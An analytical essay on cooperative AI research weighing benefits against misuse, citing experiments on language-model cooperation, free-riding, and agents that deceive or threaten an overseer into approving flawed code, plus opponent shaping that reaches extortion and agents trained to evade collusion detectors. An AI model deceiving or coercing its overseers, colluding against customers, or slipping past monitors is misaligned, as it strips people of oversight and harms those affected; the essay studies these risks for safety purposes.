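Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a method for asking this about AI safety tests in general. They were interested in "differential safety progress", meaning technical improvements that benefit safety disproportionately. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, in areas such as mathematics and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale. They then calculated the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal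 component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, so they used each model's value on it as that model's capability score. Finally, they used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the models' ranking on capability matched their ranking on each safety test.

Two popular tests of how well models satisfy human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations with capability of 79% and 62%. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. A company could therefore raise its score on the preference tests by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They also found it hard to predict which safety tests would be independent of capability, so they recommended that designers of new safety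 tests report the correlation.

A low correlation doesn't make a test good, as they point out. A test scored at random would have a correlation near zero. The method also shows only which scores tend to rise together across existing models, and a particular project may not follow that pattern.

In 2025, two groups reported that models with more reasoning ability cooperated less. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a four-player public goods game. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them in a common pot, which the experimenters double and split equally. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of their own 100 points, but if everyone contributes, each ends up with 200. Li and Shirado ran 100 one-round trials per model and compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length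 before they answer.

| Developer | Models compared | Ordinary model cooperates | Reasoning model cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99% | 93% |

GPT-4o's cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% when Li and Shirado made it reason in 15 steps. This is stronger evidence about the effect of reasoning than a comparison between models, which can differ in many other ways. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to ensure self-interest, which the description of the game never mentioned. Some of the drop may therefore come from an assumption about the goal rather than from reasoning itself.

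They also had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but the group as a whole earned less. Firms choosing an AI agent could face a social dilemma too, since each might prefer the model that leaves everyone worse off if they all choose it.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), partly funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation, tested whether models would also pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds and could not communicate. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. If all seven agents were in one group, each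 contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor. Members of one of the groups also received 20 tokens to reward or punish each other, and each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away.

Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, contributed an average of 18.7 tokens a round, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment this one was based on. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. It gave five tokens or fewer 69% of the time, while none of the four ordinary models ever gave that little.

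Other results from the same experiment fit the headline finding less well. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single run. At the high setting it also earned only 37 tokens a round, the least of any model. o1-mini contributed less than half as much and earned more. o3-mini had the highest ratio of punishment to reward, and punishment destroys tokens. GPT-4o contributed five tokens fewer than Llama and earned slightly more. Contributions are easy to count, but differential progress is about welfare, which does not always rise with contributions.

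Later experiments suggest that reasoning models respond more precisely to incentives. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested the newer reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. Their choices tended to depend more on their partner's strategy than the ordinary models' choices did. Unlike the ordinary models, they also cooperated every time in the harmony game, where cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. Failing to cooperate there helps nobody, so it looks like a failure to understand the game. This supports Tilli's warning that a less strategic agent's choices are poor evidence of its propensities.

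In the August 2026 experiment *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, every modern model except GPT-4o nearly always defected in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

The models switched to cooperating once the experimenters told them their partner was similar enough, usually at a similarity score between 60% and 80%. The size of the effect varied greatly from model to model.

In the largest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. The models were about equally good at coordinating and at thinking several steps ahead, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate around 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability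 or generation. Switching on extended thinking made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it.

Affonso concludes that capability benchmarks cannot predict how cooperative a model is. Over successive generations, the cooperation rate of Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%, while the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%. The fall at OpenAI was mostly in its smallest models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

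This means that cooperation doesn't reliably increase with general ability, so in the counterfactual adjustment, a project's contribution to cooperation isn't just progress that would have happened anyway. But *C*₀ is still hard to estimate because it depends largely on how a few companies train their models. An estimate based on one generation of models could have the wrong sign for the next.

### Measuring the harmful side

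The Cooperative AI Foundation says it is particularly likely to fund definitions and metrics that distinguish desirable from undesirable capabilities, or uses of them. According to its list of grants, it awarded $347,424 to Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan to measure cooperation by its outcomes, so that an agent gets credit for being good at promoting others' welfare as well as for caring about it. That would help with the gap between contributions and earnings in the public goods games.

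On the harmful side, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, for a 2025–2026 project on coercive capabilities. The project aims to find practical ways to measure the dual-use abilities behind coercion and to model the risk they pose at different levels. The modelling could help estimate the factual part of *w*, which need not be constant, since ten more points may matter much more in a strong agent than in a weak one.

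In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), including Hatz, distinguish three ways one AI agent can steer another. An agent persuades by offering arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning. It deceives by giving the target false information. It coerces by threatening and imposing costs, so that the target complies to avoid them.

In three of the five environments, one agent asks an overseer to approve something that the overseer has grounds to reject, such as code with a security flaw. In the other two, the agents are peers who schedule a meeting or do research together. The threats in the coercion tests were credible because the experimenters gave the first agent tools that could disrupt the overseer's work or put a named person at risk of harm, and the overseer saw the consequences in system alerts.

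They then compared runs in which they told the agent to use a particular kind of influence with runs in which they didn't. Because an agent told to coerce doesn't always try, they estimated both the effect of giving the instruction and the effect of influence in the runs where the agent attempted it. The second estimate is less reliable because the runs with an attempt may differ in other ways, and their checks suggest that it overstates the effect of coercion. Both estimates also include the benefit of extra chances, since an agent told to influence the overseer could keep trying after a rejection. In the oversight environments, deception had the largest effect, and coercion had the smallest and least consistent.

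These tests distinguish harmful from beneficial uses by the situation in which they place the agents. The overseer ought to reject the request, so any success at changing its mind is harmful. If the request deserved approval, much the same persuasive skill would be beneficial. Persuasion was the main ability that set the best agents apart from a simple baseline in the contest that Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues ran to test their definition of cooperative intelligence. A project that made agents more persuasive might therefore raise both scores, as project A does. To find out, someone would have to run both kinds of test on the same agents before and after the project, which neither paper does.

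An agent that can coerce when told to may never do so unprompted. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* tests this propensity by giving an AI manager a subordinate model that refuses to complete a task. The results differed clearly by developer, and Anthropic's models neither made threats nor lied about whether the task was done. Propensity matters most for accidents, but capability is the better guide to misuse because a malicious user will tell the agent to coerce.

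### Whether scores carry over to deployment

Sceptics can object that a score from one set of games is weak evidence of how an agent will behave once people use it. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) already treated social intelligence as relative, arguing that a measure is meaningful only once its designers have specified the other agents and the range of environments.

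 An agent may do well among allies and badly among rivals.

The contest gives this objection some support. Its 25 teams built agents around the same small language model, practised on one set of scenarios and then faced 14 new ones. Scores on the new scenarios could range from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.426, and only five agents clearly beat the baseline. Several participants reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios. Smith and colleagues think the participants may have fitted their agents too closely to those scenarios.

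Small changes to a single game can matter just as much. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100% of the time in a public goods game when it saw no history, but about 70% of the time when it saw the last 80 rounds. In a trust game, its cooperation rate was 10% with no history, 54% with one round and 7% with 40. Llama 3.3 70B stayed at or near 100% in the public goods game throughout. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Looking only at the first nine rounds would have missed the difference that matters most when an agent can cheat and leave.

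The objection is a good reason not to treat a single score as a fact about an agent, but it doesn't make testing pointless. Held-out scenarios exposed the gap in the contest, and some results recur in very different settings. For example, GPT-5 Nano was the least cooperative model in Affonso's games, and it also captured the smallest share of the gain from collusion when Lee put copies of one model in charge of all four firms.

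Poor carry-over from tests to deployment is also likely to reduce the benefits more than the harms. A skill counts as beneficial only if it helps across many settings, but someone who wants to do harm can choose a single setting where it works. Suppose that only half of each project's gain in cooperation survives in deployment, while the gain in coercive skill survives in full. Using the original scores, before any counterfactual adjustment, A then adds 6 to cooperation and 10 to coercive skill, and B adds 2.5 and 1. A is better only if *w* is below about 0.39. A researcher who sets *w* at 0.6 would have chosen A based on the tests, where its net benefit is 6 and B's is 4.4, but in deployment A would have no net benefit and B would have 1.9.

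## Research directions judged safer or riskier

Test scores are little help in judging how risky a research direction is, so researchers mostly rely on reasoning about who would use its methods and what for. This reasoning leads to quite different conclusions for five directions that people in the field have proposed or already work on.

### Safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. It makes a breakdown in bargaining less harmful without settling who gets what.

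Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, explain the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or refrain. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, gaining 5 while the other loses 5, so by default both commissions raise an army. That leaves them with this game:

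| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country would like to demand while the other refrains, and it is hard to predict what two clever commissions will do. In the equilibrium that treats both alike, each country demands a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen and each country gets an average payoff of 0.75.

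Suppose each country tells its commission not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3, just like war. The commissions face the same table as before, so they should make the same choices. But a clash without armies is actually worth 1 to each country, and the other outcomes keep their values. If each commission demands a quarter of the time, each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1. If each demands half the time, it rises from 0 to 1. If Aliceland always demands and Bobbesia always refrains, they get 2 and 0 under either set of instructions, so neither is worse off. The countries can therefore agree to the change without predicting what their commissions will do.

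Each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives the same ones, because a country that disarmed alone could lose 5. The argument also assumes that the commissions ignore any option that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob has already made his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the adverts, she can threaten to burn the money instead. Her threat is as likely to work as before, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*,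 Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the first post about it a year later.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to build surrogate goals into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a money-burning threat that would cost the threatener the same. They wanted the model to give in to both equally often. Telling the model to adopt the goal worked badly. Having it translate the burning threat into an ordinary one, then answer that in a fresh context with no mention of surrogate goals, worked much better. Fine-tuning worked about as well but had more side effects. The models are now old, and they had a more basic weakness. Without special instructions, they often gave in to pointless threats.

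The Center on Long-Term Risk calls safe Pareto improvements "unusually robust". The parties don't have to agree on what a fair deal would be. Each still demands what it would have demanded anyway, so using a safe Pareto improvement doesn't make a clash more likely or anyone easier to exploit.

That second claim is the most doubtful, because making a clash less harmful may tempt someone to demand more. Aliceland's commission has orders to treat a clash as a disaster, but its government knows that it wouldn't be one and could appoint a more aggressive commission. If that commission demands every time, while Bobbesia's still demands a quarter of the time, Aliceland averages 1.75 and Bobbesia 0.25, compared with the 0.75 Bobbesia would have had without the agreement. The centre answers that Bobbesia should take part only if Aliceland's demands would have been the same had Bobbesia refused. To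 check this, Bobbesia has to know what Aliceland would have done in a situation that never arose. AI agents that can read each other's code may be able to do that, but it would be hard for anyone else.

There may also be several safe Pareto improvements. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, in which each driver gets −9 in a crash, and otherwise the winner gets 5 and the loser gets 1. If both drivers expect to win, no fixed compromise will appeal to both. Instead, each writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they bind themselves to act on the result in a way that makes every outcome better for at least one of them and worse for neither. The winner still gets 5, but a payment raises the loser's payoff to 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash 5 times in 12 and otherwise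 both swerve, which is worth −2 to each instead of −9. In randomly generated games, allowing payments made such improvements more common and larger.

But with more options, the parties can disagree about which to use, and they must then bargain over that choice. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) offers a partial solution called renegotiation. Agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if they end up in conflict, each proposes less damaging outcomes and they take one that both proposed. For example, two AIs that fail to agree might still fight for control, but without using a doomsday device. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports conditions under which each agent would want to join such a scheme, but they include assumptions it would like to relax, such as that agents commit independently and don't expect non-participants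 to bargain harder.

Oesterheld has raised a different problem. Even if everyone does better under the improved policy than under some default, it doesn't follow that they should choose it over a third policy. Bob might do better still with an agent that never gives in to threats, although that would harm Alice, and more threats could be carried out against Bob if she didn't believe the agent would refuse.

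Surrogate goals can also be hard to calibrate. *Surrogate goals and private information*, a 2019 analysis, shows that the target's bargaining position gets worse if the threatener finds the surrogate threat more attractive than the original one. The target rarely knows the threatener's costs well enough to rule this out. Baumann also acknowledges in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that the method does nothing to stop extortion from succeeding, so a malicious agent could still use extortion to become more powerful.

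Most of these objections are about whether the method will work, and few are about how someone could use it to harm others, so it is one of the safer directions. The main misuse concern is that the method relies on transparency, which can also encourage aggressive commitments, as the centre acknowledges in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. This judgment would change if experiments showed that agents raise their demands once they expect a clash to do little damage.

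### Opponent shaping

Most learning agents adjust to what others are doing now. An agent that uses opponent shaping also takes into account how its own behaviour will change what the others learn. Foerster and colleagues introduced the approach in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), usually shortened to LOLA.

*LOQA* (2024), a paper on a later method, explains how LOLA differs from ordinary learning. Let *θ*¹ and *θ*² be the settings that determine how agents 1 and 2 behave, and let *V*¹ be agent 1's expected payoff. An ordinary learner adjusts *θ*¹ to increase *V*¹(*θ*¹, *θ*²). A LOLA learner adjusts it to increase *V*¹(*θ*¹, *θ*² + Δ*θ*²), where Δ*θ*² is the learning step that agent 2 is about to take. That step depends on *θ*¹, so agent 1 can influence it.

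For example, suppose A and B play the earlier prisoner's dilemma many times (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 5 and 0 if only one defects). A plays tit-for-tat, copying whatever B did in the previous round. B then gets 3 a round by always cooperating and 1 by always defecting, so B learns to cooperate and both get 3.

But A can do better than tit-for-tat by cooperating only 60% of the time after B has cooperated, and never after B has defected. B then gets 1.8 a round by always cooperating, 1.7 by alternating and 1 by always defecting. B still learns to cooperate, but A now gets 3.8. Since the update counts only A's payoff, it favours this policy over tit-for-tat whenever B is a simple learner. If B also anticipates what A will learn, B can withhold cooperation until A offers a better deal, and the two may end up with tit-for-tat.

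Two LOLA learners can arrive at tit-for-tat by playing each other. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) found that this depends on how much weight each learner gives to the other's next learning step. The learners always defected when that weight was very small, and almost always ended up cooperating when each assumed the other was learning about three times as fast as it really was.

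LOLA had a built-in limit on misuse, because it needed access to the inside of the other agent's learning process. It also looked only a short way ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both limits. Its agent treats each whole game as a single move in a larger game. It learns by trial and error which behaviour in one game leads to better results in later games, after the opponent has learned from it, so it needs no access to the opponent's workings.

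That technical advance also makes opponent shaping easier to use on someone who hasn't agreed to it. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), all the shaping methods tested against an ordinary learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma reached policies resembling extortion. In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the Shaper method scored 0.9 a round and its opponent −0.9, whereas both would get 0 if they played well. A version without enough memory of past rounds stayed near 0, so whoever builds the agent has some control over how exploitative it can be. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the approach to language models.

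In the prisoner's dilemma, the exploited party, B, still gets 1.8 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection, so a supporter of shaping could argue that an unequal deal is better than none. That argument doesn't apply to matching pennies, where shaping creates no value and the winner's gains all come from the loser. Someone who publishes a general shaping method can't control which kind of game people use it in.

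Narrower methods can provide the benefits. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) gives agents an extra reward for reciprocating, which achieves many of the effects of shaping with ordinary learning methods. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) has an outsider do the shaping by anticipating what each agent will learn and using rewards and punishments to make cooperation worthwhile. An outsider with no stake in the outcome has no reason to exploit the agents, though someone still has to verify that it has no stake.

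Of the five directions, opponent shaping has the clearest route to misuse, and the foundation already lists it among the abilities to be careful with. It would look much safer if someone found a version that reliably left simple learners better off than they would otherwise be, in competitive games as well as in social dilemmas. The risk also depends on how much deployed agents learn from each other. A shaper can't change the weights of a model that stays fixed between releases, but it might still influence what the model picks up within a long exchange, or the records a company uses to train the next version.

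### Spite and other conflict-seeking preferences

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least in some conditions, wants to frustrate what others want as an end in itself. This includes vengefulness and hatred of a particular group, but not punishing someone purely to deter others.

The desert game shows why spite can be harmless at low levels but disastrous just past a threshold. Suppose a country subtracts *s* times the other country's payoff from its own. If the other side demands, yielding is worth −2*s* and war is worth −3 + 3*s*, so the country prefers war once *s* is greater than 0.6. It also prefers to demand when the other side refrains, so it always demands, and two such countries always go to war.

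But if only one country is spiteful and the other knows it, the other will back down, and the spiteful one gets 2 every time. Macé and colleagues think training could favour spite because an agent gets better deals when others believe it will fight no matter what. Training could also produce spite more directly, by rewarding agents for outdoing their rivals or by having them imitate vengeful people. Or spite could arise by accident, when a model applies something it learned in training to situations where it doesn't fit.

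The proposals for reducing spite in AI agents are mostly easy changes to training. Developers could score agents on how well they do rather than on whether they beat others, replace games that only one side can win, and filter out examples of vengeful behavior. Distinguishing spite from justified punishment is harder, but it matters because an agent that never punishes anyone is easy to exploit.

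Unusually, this direction is meant to help even if alignment fails. Agents tend to protect their own preferences, so a preference that forms early may last. If developers lose control of what an AI wants but have at least kept it from wanting others to suffer, it may be less likely to start a ruinous war or cause suffering on purpose.

This depends on whether early training predictably shapes the final goals of a misaligned AI. On one view, an AI picks up rough motives during training that later become lasting goals. Developers would then have to predict both which motives a given kind of training produces and what those motives turn into. On the other view, early motives don't matter much, and the final goals depend on what the training rewards and which solutions the model finds easiest to learn. Removing rewards for spite could still help in that case, unless the model only pretends to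 share the goals of its training. Macé and colleagues are not confident that either route will work and say which discoveries would make them give up, such as evidence that nobody can predict how early motives affect final goals.

Reducing spite can also backfire. An aligned AI with a reputation for being forgiving may get worse offers from a ruthless one, as in the desert game. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because other agents often won't know how spiteful an AI is or will have already made up their minds. Overall, they consider the work "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

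Research on spite carries a further risk because testing whether a change in training removes spite requires a spiteful model for comparison. The obvious way to get one is to train it under the conditions researchers hope to avoid. A reliable method for doing this would be useful to anyone who wants others to take their threats seriously. Small models that can only play simple games carry little of this risk, but they provide less evidence about how a capable system would behave. It seems sensible to start with work that doesn't require producing spiteful models, such as checking whether existing models are spiteful and removing the incentives for spite.

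Oesterheld gives an example of the second in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (July 2026). Tournaments meant to find cooperative strategies can reward spite, because organisers usually rank the entrants. An entrant that can secretly lower an opponent's score by 100 points gains no points by doing so, but it may move up the ranking. It might even give up a few of its own points to do it.

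Oesterheld's solution is to split the entrants into two groups. Each agent plays only against agents in the other group, and the organisers rank it only against its own, so it never benefits from an opponent's loss. However, each agent meets only about half as many opponents, which makes the scores less reliable. Outsiders could also undo the fix by combining the groups into one ranking and giving the prestige to the overall winner. Oesterheld guesses that spite made little difference in past prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offered few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much oneself, but he expects more opportunities in complex games. The idea is hard to misuse, and organisers can adopt it before anyone settles how goals form in training.

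### Detecting collusion

A collusion detector looks for signs that agents that should be acting independently are working together. It can compare prices with a competitive benchmark, analyze the agents' messages and reasoning, or disturb the market and measure the agents' response. When one AI checks another's work, a developer might plant an obvious error and see whether the checker reports it.

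People have good reason to consider collusion detection robustly beneficial. A detector gives the agents no new skill, and it protects the customers and overseers whom collusion harms. Regulators and AI developers can both use it. It may also make other work in the field safer, since people could deploy more cooperative agents if they could reliably notice when cooperation harmed outsiders.

Research on detecting collusion could backfire if developers train agents against the detectors. If a developer penalises agents whenever a detector flags them, the agents may stop colluding, or they may learn to collude in ways the detector misses, and the developer would see the same fall in alarms either way. Publishing a detector makes this kind of training easier for anyone who wants an agent that passes the test. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping one detector out of training and using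 it only for a final check.

False alarms are another problem when collusion is rare. Suppose 20 markets in 1,000 contain colluding agents, and a detector catches 90% of them but flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 18 colluding markets and 49 honest ones, so nearly three alarms in four are false. Firms may avoid harmless cooperation, such as agents warning each other about a security flaw, if regulators act on every alarm, but the detector adds little if regulators ignore most of them.

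A collusion detector can also help the colluders. A cartel has to notice when a member secretly cuts its price, and a tool that shows a regulator which seller has stopped following the pattern also shows the cartel. In Lee's simulated markets, some sellers profited by pricing just below the others. With a good detector, the others could have found and punished them.

These costs are real, but a cartel already has strong incentives to watch its own members, while customers usually have no tool for detecting collusion. The case for detection therefore seems stronger than the case against it, particularly where a regulator can see data that the sellers can't. It would weaken if detectors repeatedly failed against agents trained to evade them, because people might then trust a market or an AI overseer because of a meaningless clean result. The overseer in the metals-market experiment, which stopped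 working once the sellers' survival seemed threatened, is early evidence of this risk.

### Tools that help people negotiate and deliberate

Cooperative AI also includes AI that helps people cooperate with each other. A negotiating tool might look for a deal using limits that each side discloses only to it. A deliberation tool might collect the views of a large group, draft a statement that most could accept, ask for objections and revise it. The Cooperative AI Foundation has shown growing interest in this area, publishing a post in July 2026 on delegating deliberation to AI representatives and another in August on a workshop about AI and democracy.

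Suppose a seller would accept anything above 80 and a buyer would pay up to 100. If the seller claims to need 95 and the buyer claims to have only 85, they walk away and lose a combined gain of 20. A tool with access to both true limits could propose 90, leaving each of them 10 better off.

Research on AI that helps people reach agreements appeals to those who worry about dual use because humans still make the decisions, and because better agreements could help with almost any other problem, including how to reach agreements about AI itself. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make a similar case in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that people have some control over when particular applications of AI arrive, even if general progress is hard to influence, so developers could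 speed up helpful applications, including ones for coordination and for forming accurate beliefs, instead of waiting for them to emerge.

This argument avoids a difficulty common in the field because it doesn't require anyone to slow down a dangerous technology. But it does assume that people can tell helpful applications from harmful ones. The tool in the example has information showing that the buyer would pay 100. If the company running the tool secretly favours the seller, the tool can propose 99, and the buyer will probably accept, believing it is the best deal available. A deliberation tool gives similar power to whoever controls the drafting, because a group that agrees to a reasonable-sounding compromise may never see the alternatives the tool left out.

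Even an honest tool serves only the people who use it. Landlords could use it to coordinate rents as easily as neighbours could use it to settle a dispute. It might also widen existing gaps if large companies and governments adopt good negotiating tools years before everyone else. Developers can reduce some of these risks by letting outsiders audit the tool, encrypting what each side reveals and giving people outside the negotiation a way to object. The case for such tools would be considerably stronger with evidence that users reach fairer agreements without harming outsiders, and considerably weaker with evidence that operators could shift outcomes through small changes that users don't notice.

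### How the five compare

| Direction | Main benefit | Main misuse | Would it happen anyway? | Strongest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Pareto improvements | Failed bargaining does less damage | Demanding more because a clash is cheap | Probably, but perhaps too late | Whether parties would keep their demands the same |
| Opponent shaping | Self-interested learners come to reciprocate | Exploiting simpler learners | Likely, since it pays the user | Whether anyone can get reciprocity without extortion |
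| Reducing spite | Fewer ruinous conflicts, even if alignment fails | Using the recipe in reverse to build vengeful agents | Partly, where spite is visible and bad for business | Whether early training shapes a misaligned AI's goals |
| Detecting collusion | Protects customers and AI oversight | Training agents to evade it, or policing a cartel | Partly, for markets; less so elsewhere | Whether detectors survive agents that try to evade them |
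| Negotiation and deliberation tools | People reach agreements they would have missed | Steering users, or agreeing at others' expense | Commercial versions, yes; neutral ones, less likely | Whether the benefits reach people outside the agreement |

The fourth column is mostly informed guesswork. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but justifies its work on them by the chance that early systems will make hasty commitments that rule them out. The experiments in the previous section suggest that general progress won't reliably bring cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (September 2026) describes experiments in which recent models defected in one-round social dilemmas with or without reasoning.

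Allan Dafoe, who helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation and now works at Google DeepMind, offers a more general way to think about what would happen anyway. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that a new technology only makes new choices possible, and that military and economic competition then forces people to take them. Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others have to adopt it or fall behind. He also thinks that the effects of attempts to change history sometimes fade, much as the German and Japanese economies returned to their earlier paths within a decade of the Second World War. He advises putting effort where it will have a lasting effect and not where competition will cancel it out.

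By this standard, opponent shaping needs the least help from researchers who care about the public good, because companies will want the advantage of an agent that can shape others. Safe Pareto improvements are unusually well placed because everyone who adopts one is supposed to gain, so competition shouldn't work against them once the parties can verify each other's instructions. Reducing spite and detecting collusion are harder to sustain, because a firm may lose deals by making its agent less frightening, and sellers who profit from high prices won't pay for a detector. Both probably need a regulator, a large customer or an AI developer to insist on them, so work on them is less likely to happen without outside support.

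Dafoe suspects that people often overstate how much early choices lock in later technology, which is a reason to doubt that a good training method adopted today will still shape AI systems in thirty years. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's argument for differential progress doesn't require such lasting influence. It works if a protective tool arrives a year or two before the danger, even if competition would eventually have produced both.

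## Irreversible steps and the value of waiting

A researcher who can't tell whether her work will do more good than harm may prefer to wait until she knows more. Waiting makes most sense before an irreversible step, which is why the Cooperative AI Foundation advises caution about research, publication and deployment. But these steps differ greatly in how reversible they are, and delay can also do irreversible harm.

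### What can be undone

In a trivial sense, everything is irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. He suggests asking what it would cost to restore the earlier state, which makes reversibility a matter of degree.

Starting a project is the easiest step to undo, because the researcher can stop. Stopping doesn't recover the time and money spent, and it doesn't erase the code, the skills people have gained, or their interest in seeing the work continue. A doctoral student two years into a thesis on opponent shaping is unlikely to drop it because of a new worry.

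Telling colleagues is harder to undo because nobody can make them forget. But the researcher knows who they are, so she can ask them to keep the result to themselves and warn them if she later finds a danger. Leaving out the technical details helps less than one might expect, since anyone who hears that a method works knows it's worth looking for.

Once a researcher publishes a result, she no longer knows who has it. She can retract the paper, but a retraction mainly warns readers not to rely on it. That warning is useful if the result is wrong, but it doesn't stop a dangerous method from working. Readers keep their copies, other groups keep the code and their own replications, and later papers explain the idea again. Language models may have learned it from their training data. Announcing that a paper was too dangerous to leave online could also bring it new readers. Cotton-Barratt makes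 the related point that drawing attention to information can have effects even when it is already public.

In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. According to Sandberg, officials told him that the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in the project that produced the stealth bomber. By the time Moscow could have recognized the mistake, it was too late for withdrawing the book to help.

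How fully a deployment can be undone depends on who holds the model. If a company runs an AI negotiator on its own servers, it can change the model or switch it off. That doesn't reverse the deals the negotiator has already made, and customers who depend on it will resist losing it. If the company instead releases the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and run the model privately. Taking down the official download only prevents new copies from that source. People who already have the weights can keep using them and retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

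An irreversible step calls for caution only if the change is also for the worse and large enough to matter. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody takes special precautions against it. A released model can't be recalled, but one that bargains slightly too aggressively may do little damage before better models replace it. A general method for making threats credible could stay useful for much longer.

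### Option value

Economists have explained precisely why irreversible steps deserve extra care. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging when nobody yet knows how much each choice is worth. The authorities can preserve the forest now and still allow logging later, but they can't get the forest back once it has been logged. Preserving it has extra value because it lets them use whatever they learn in the meantime.

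Claude Henry published the same idea in the same year. The OECD, in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Many writers call it option value. Sunstein reports that Fisher later set out three conditions for it. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, there must be a prospect of reducing that uncertainty with time, and at least one choice must be irreversible.

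Suppose a researcher has a method that will do 10 points of good if it is safe and 30 points of harm if it isn't. She thinks there is a 0.8 probability that it is safe. Publishing now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points on average.

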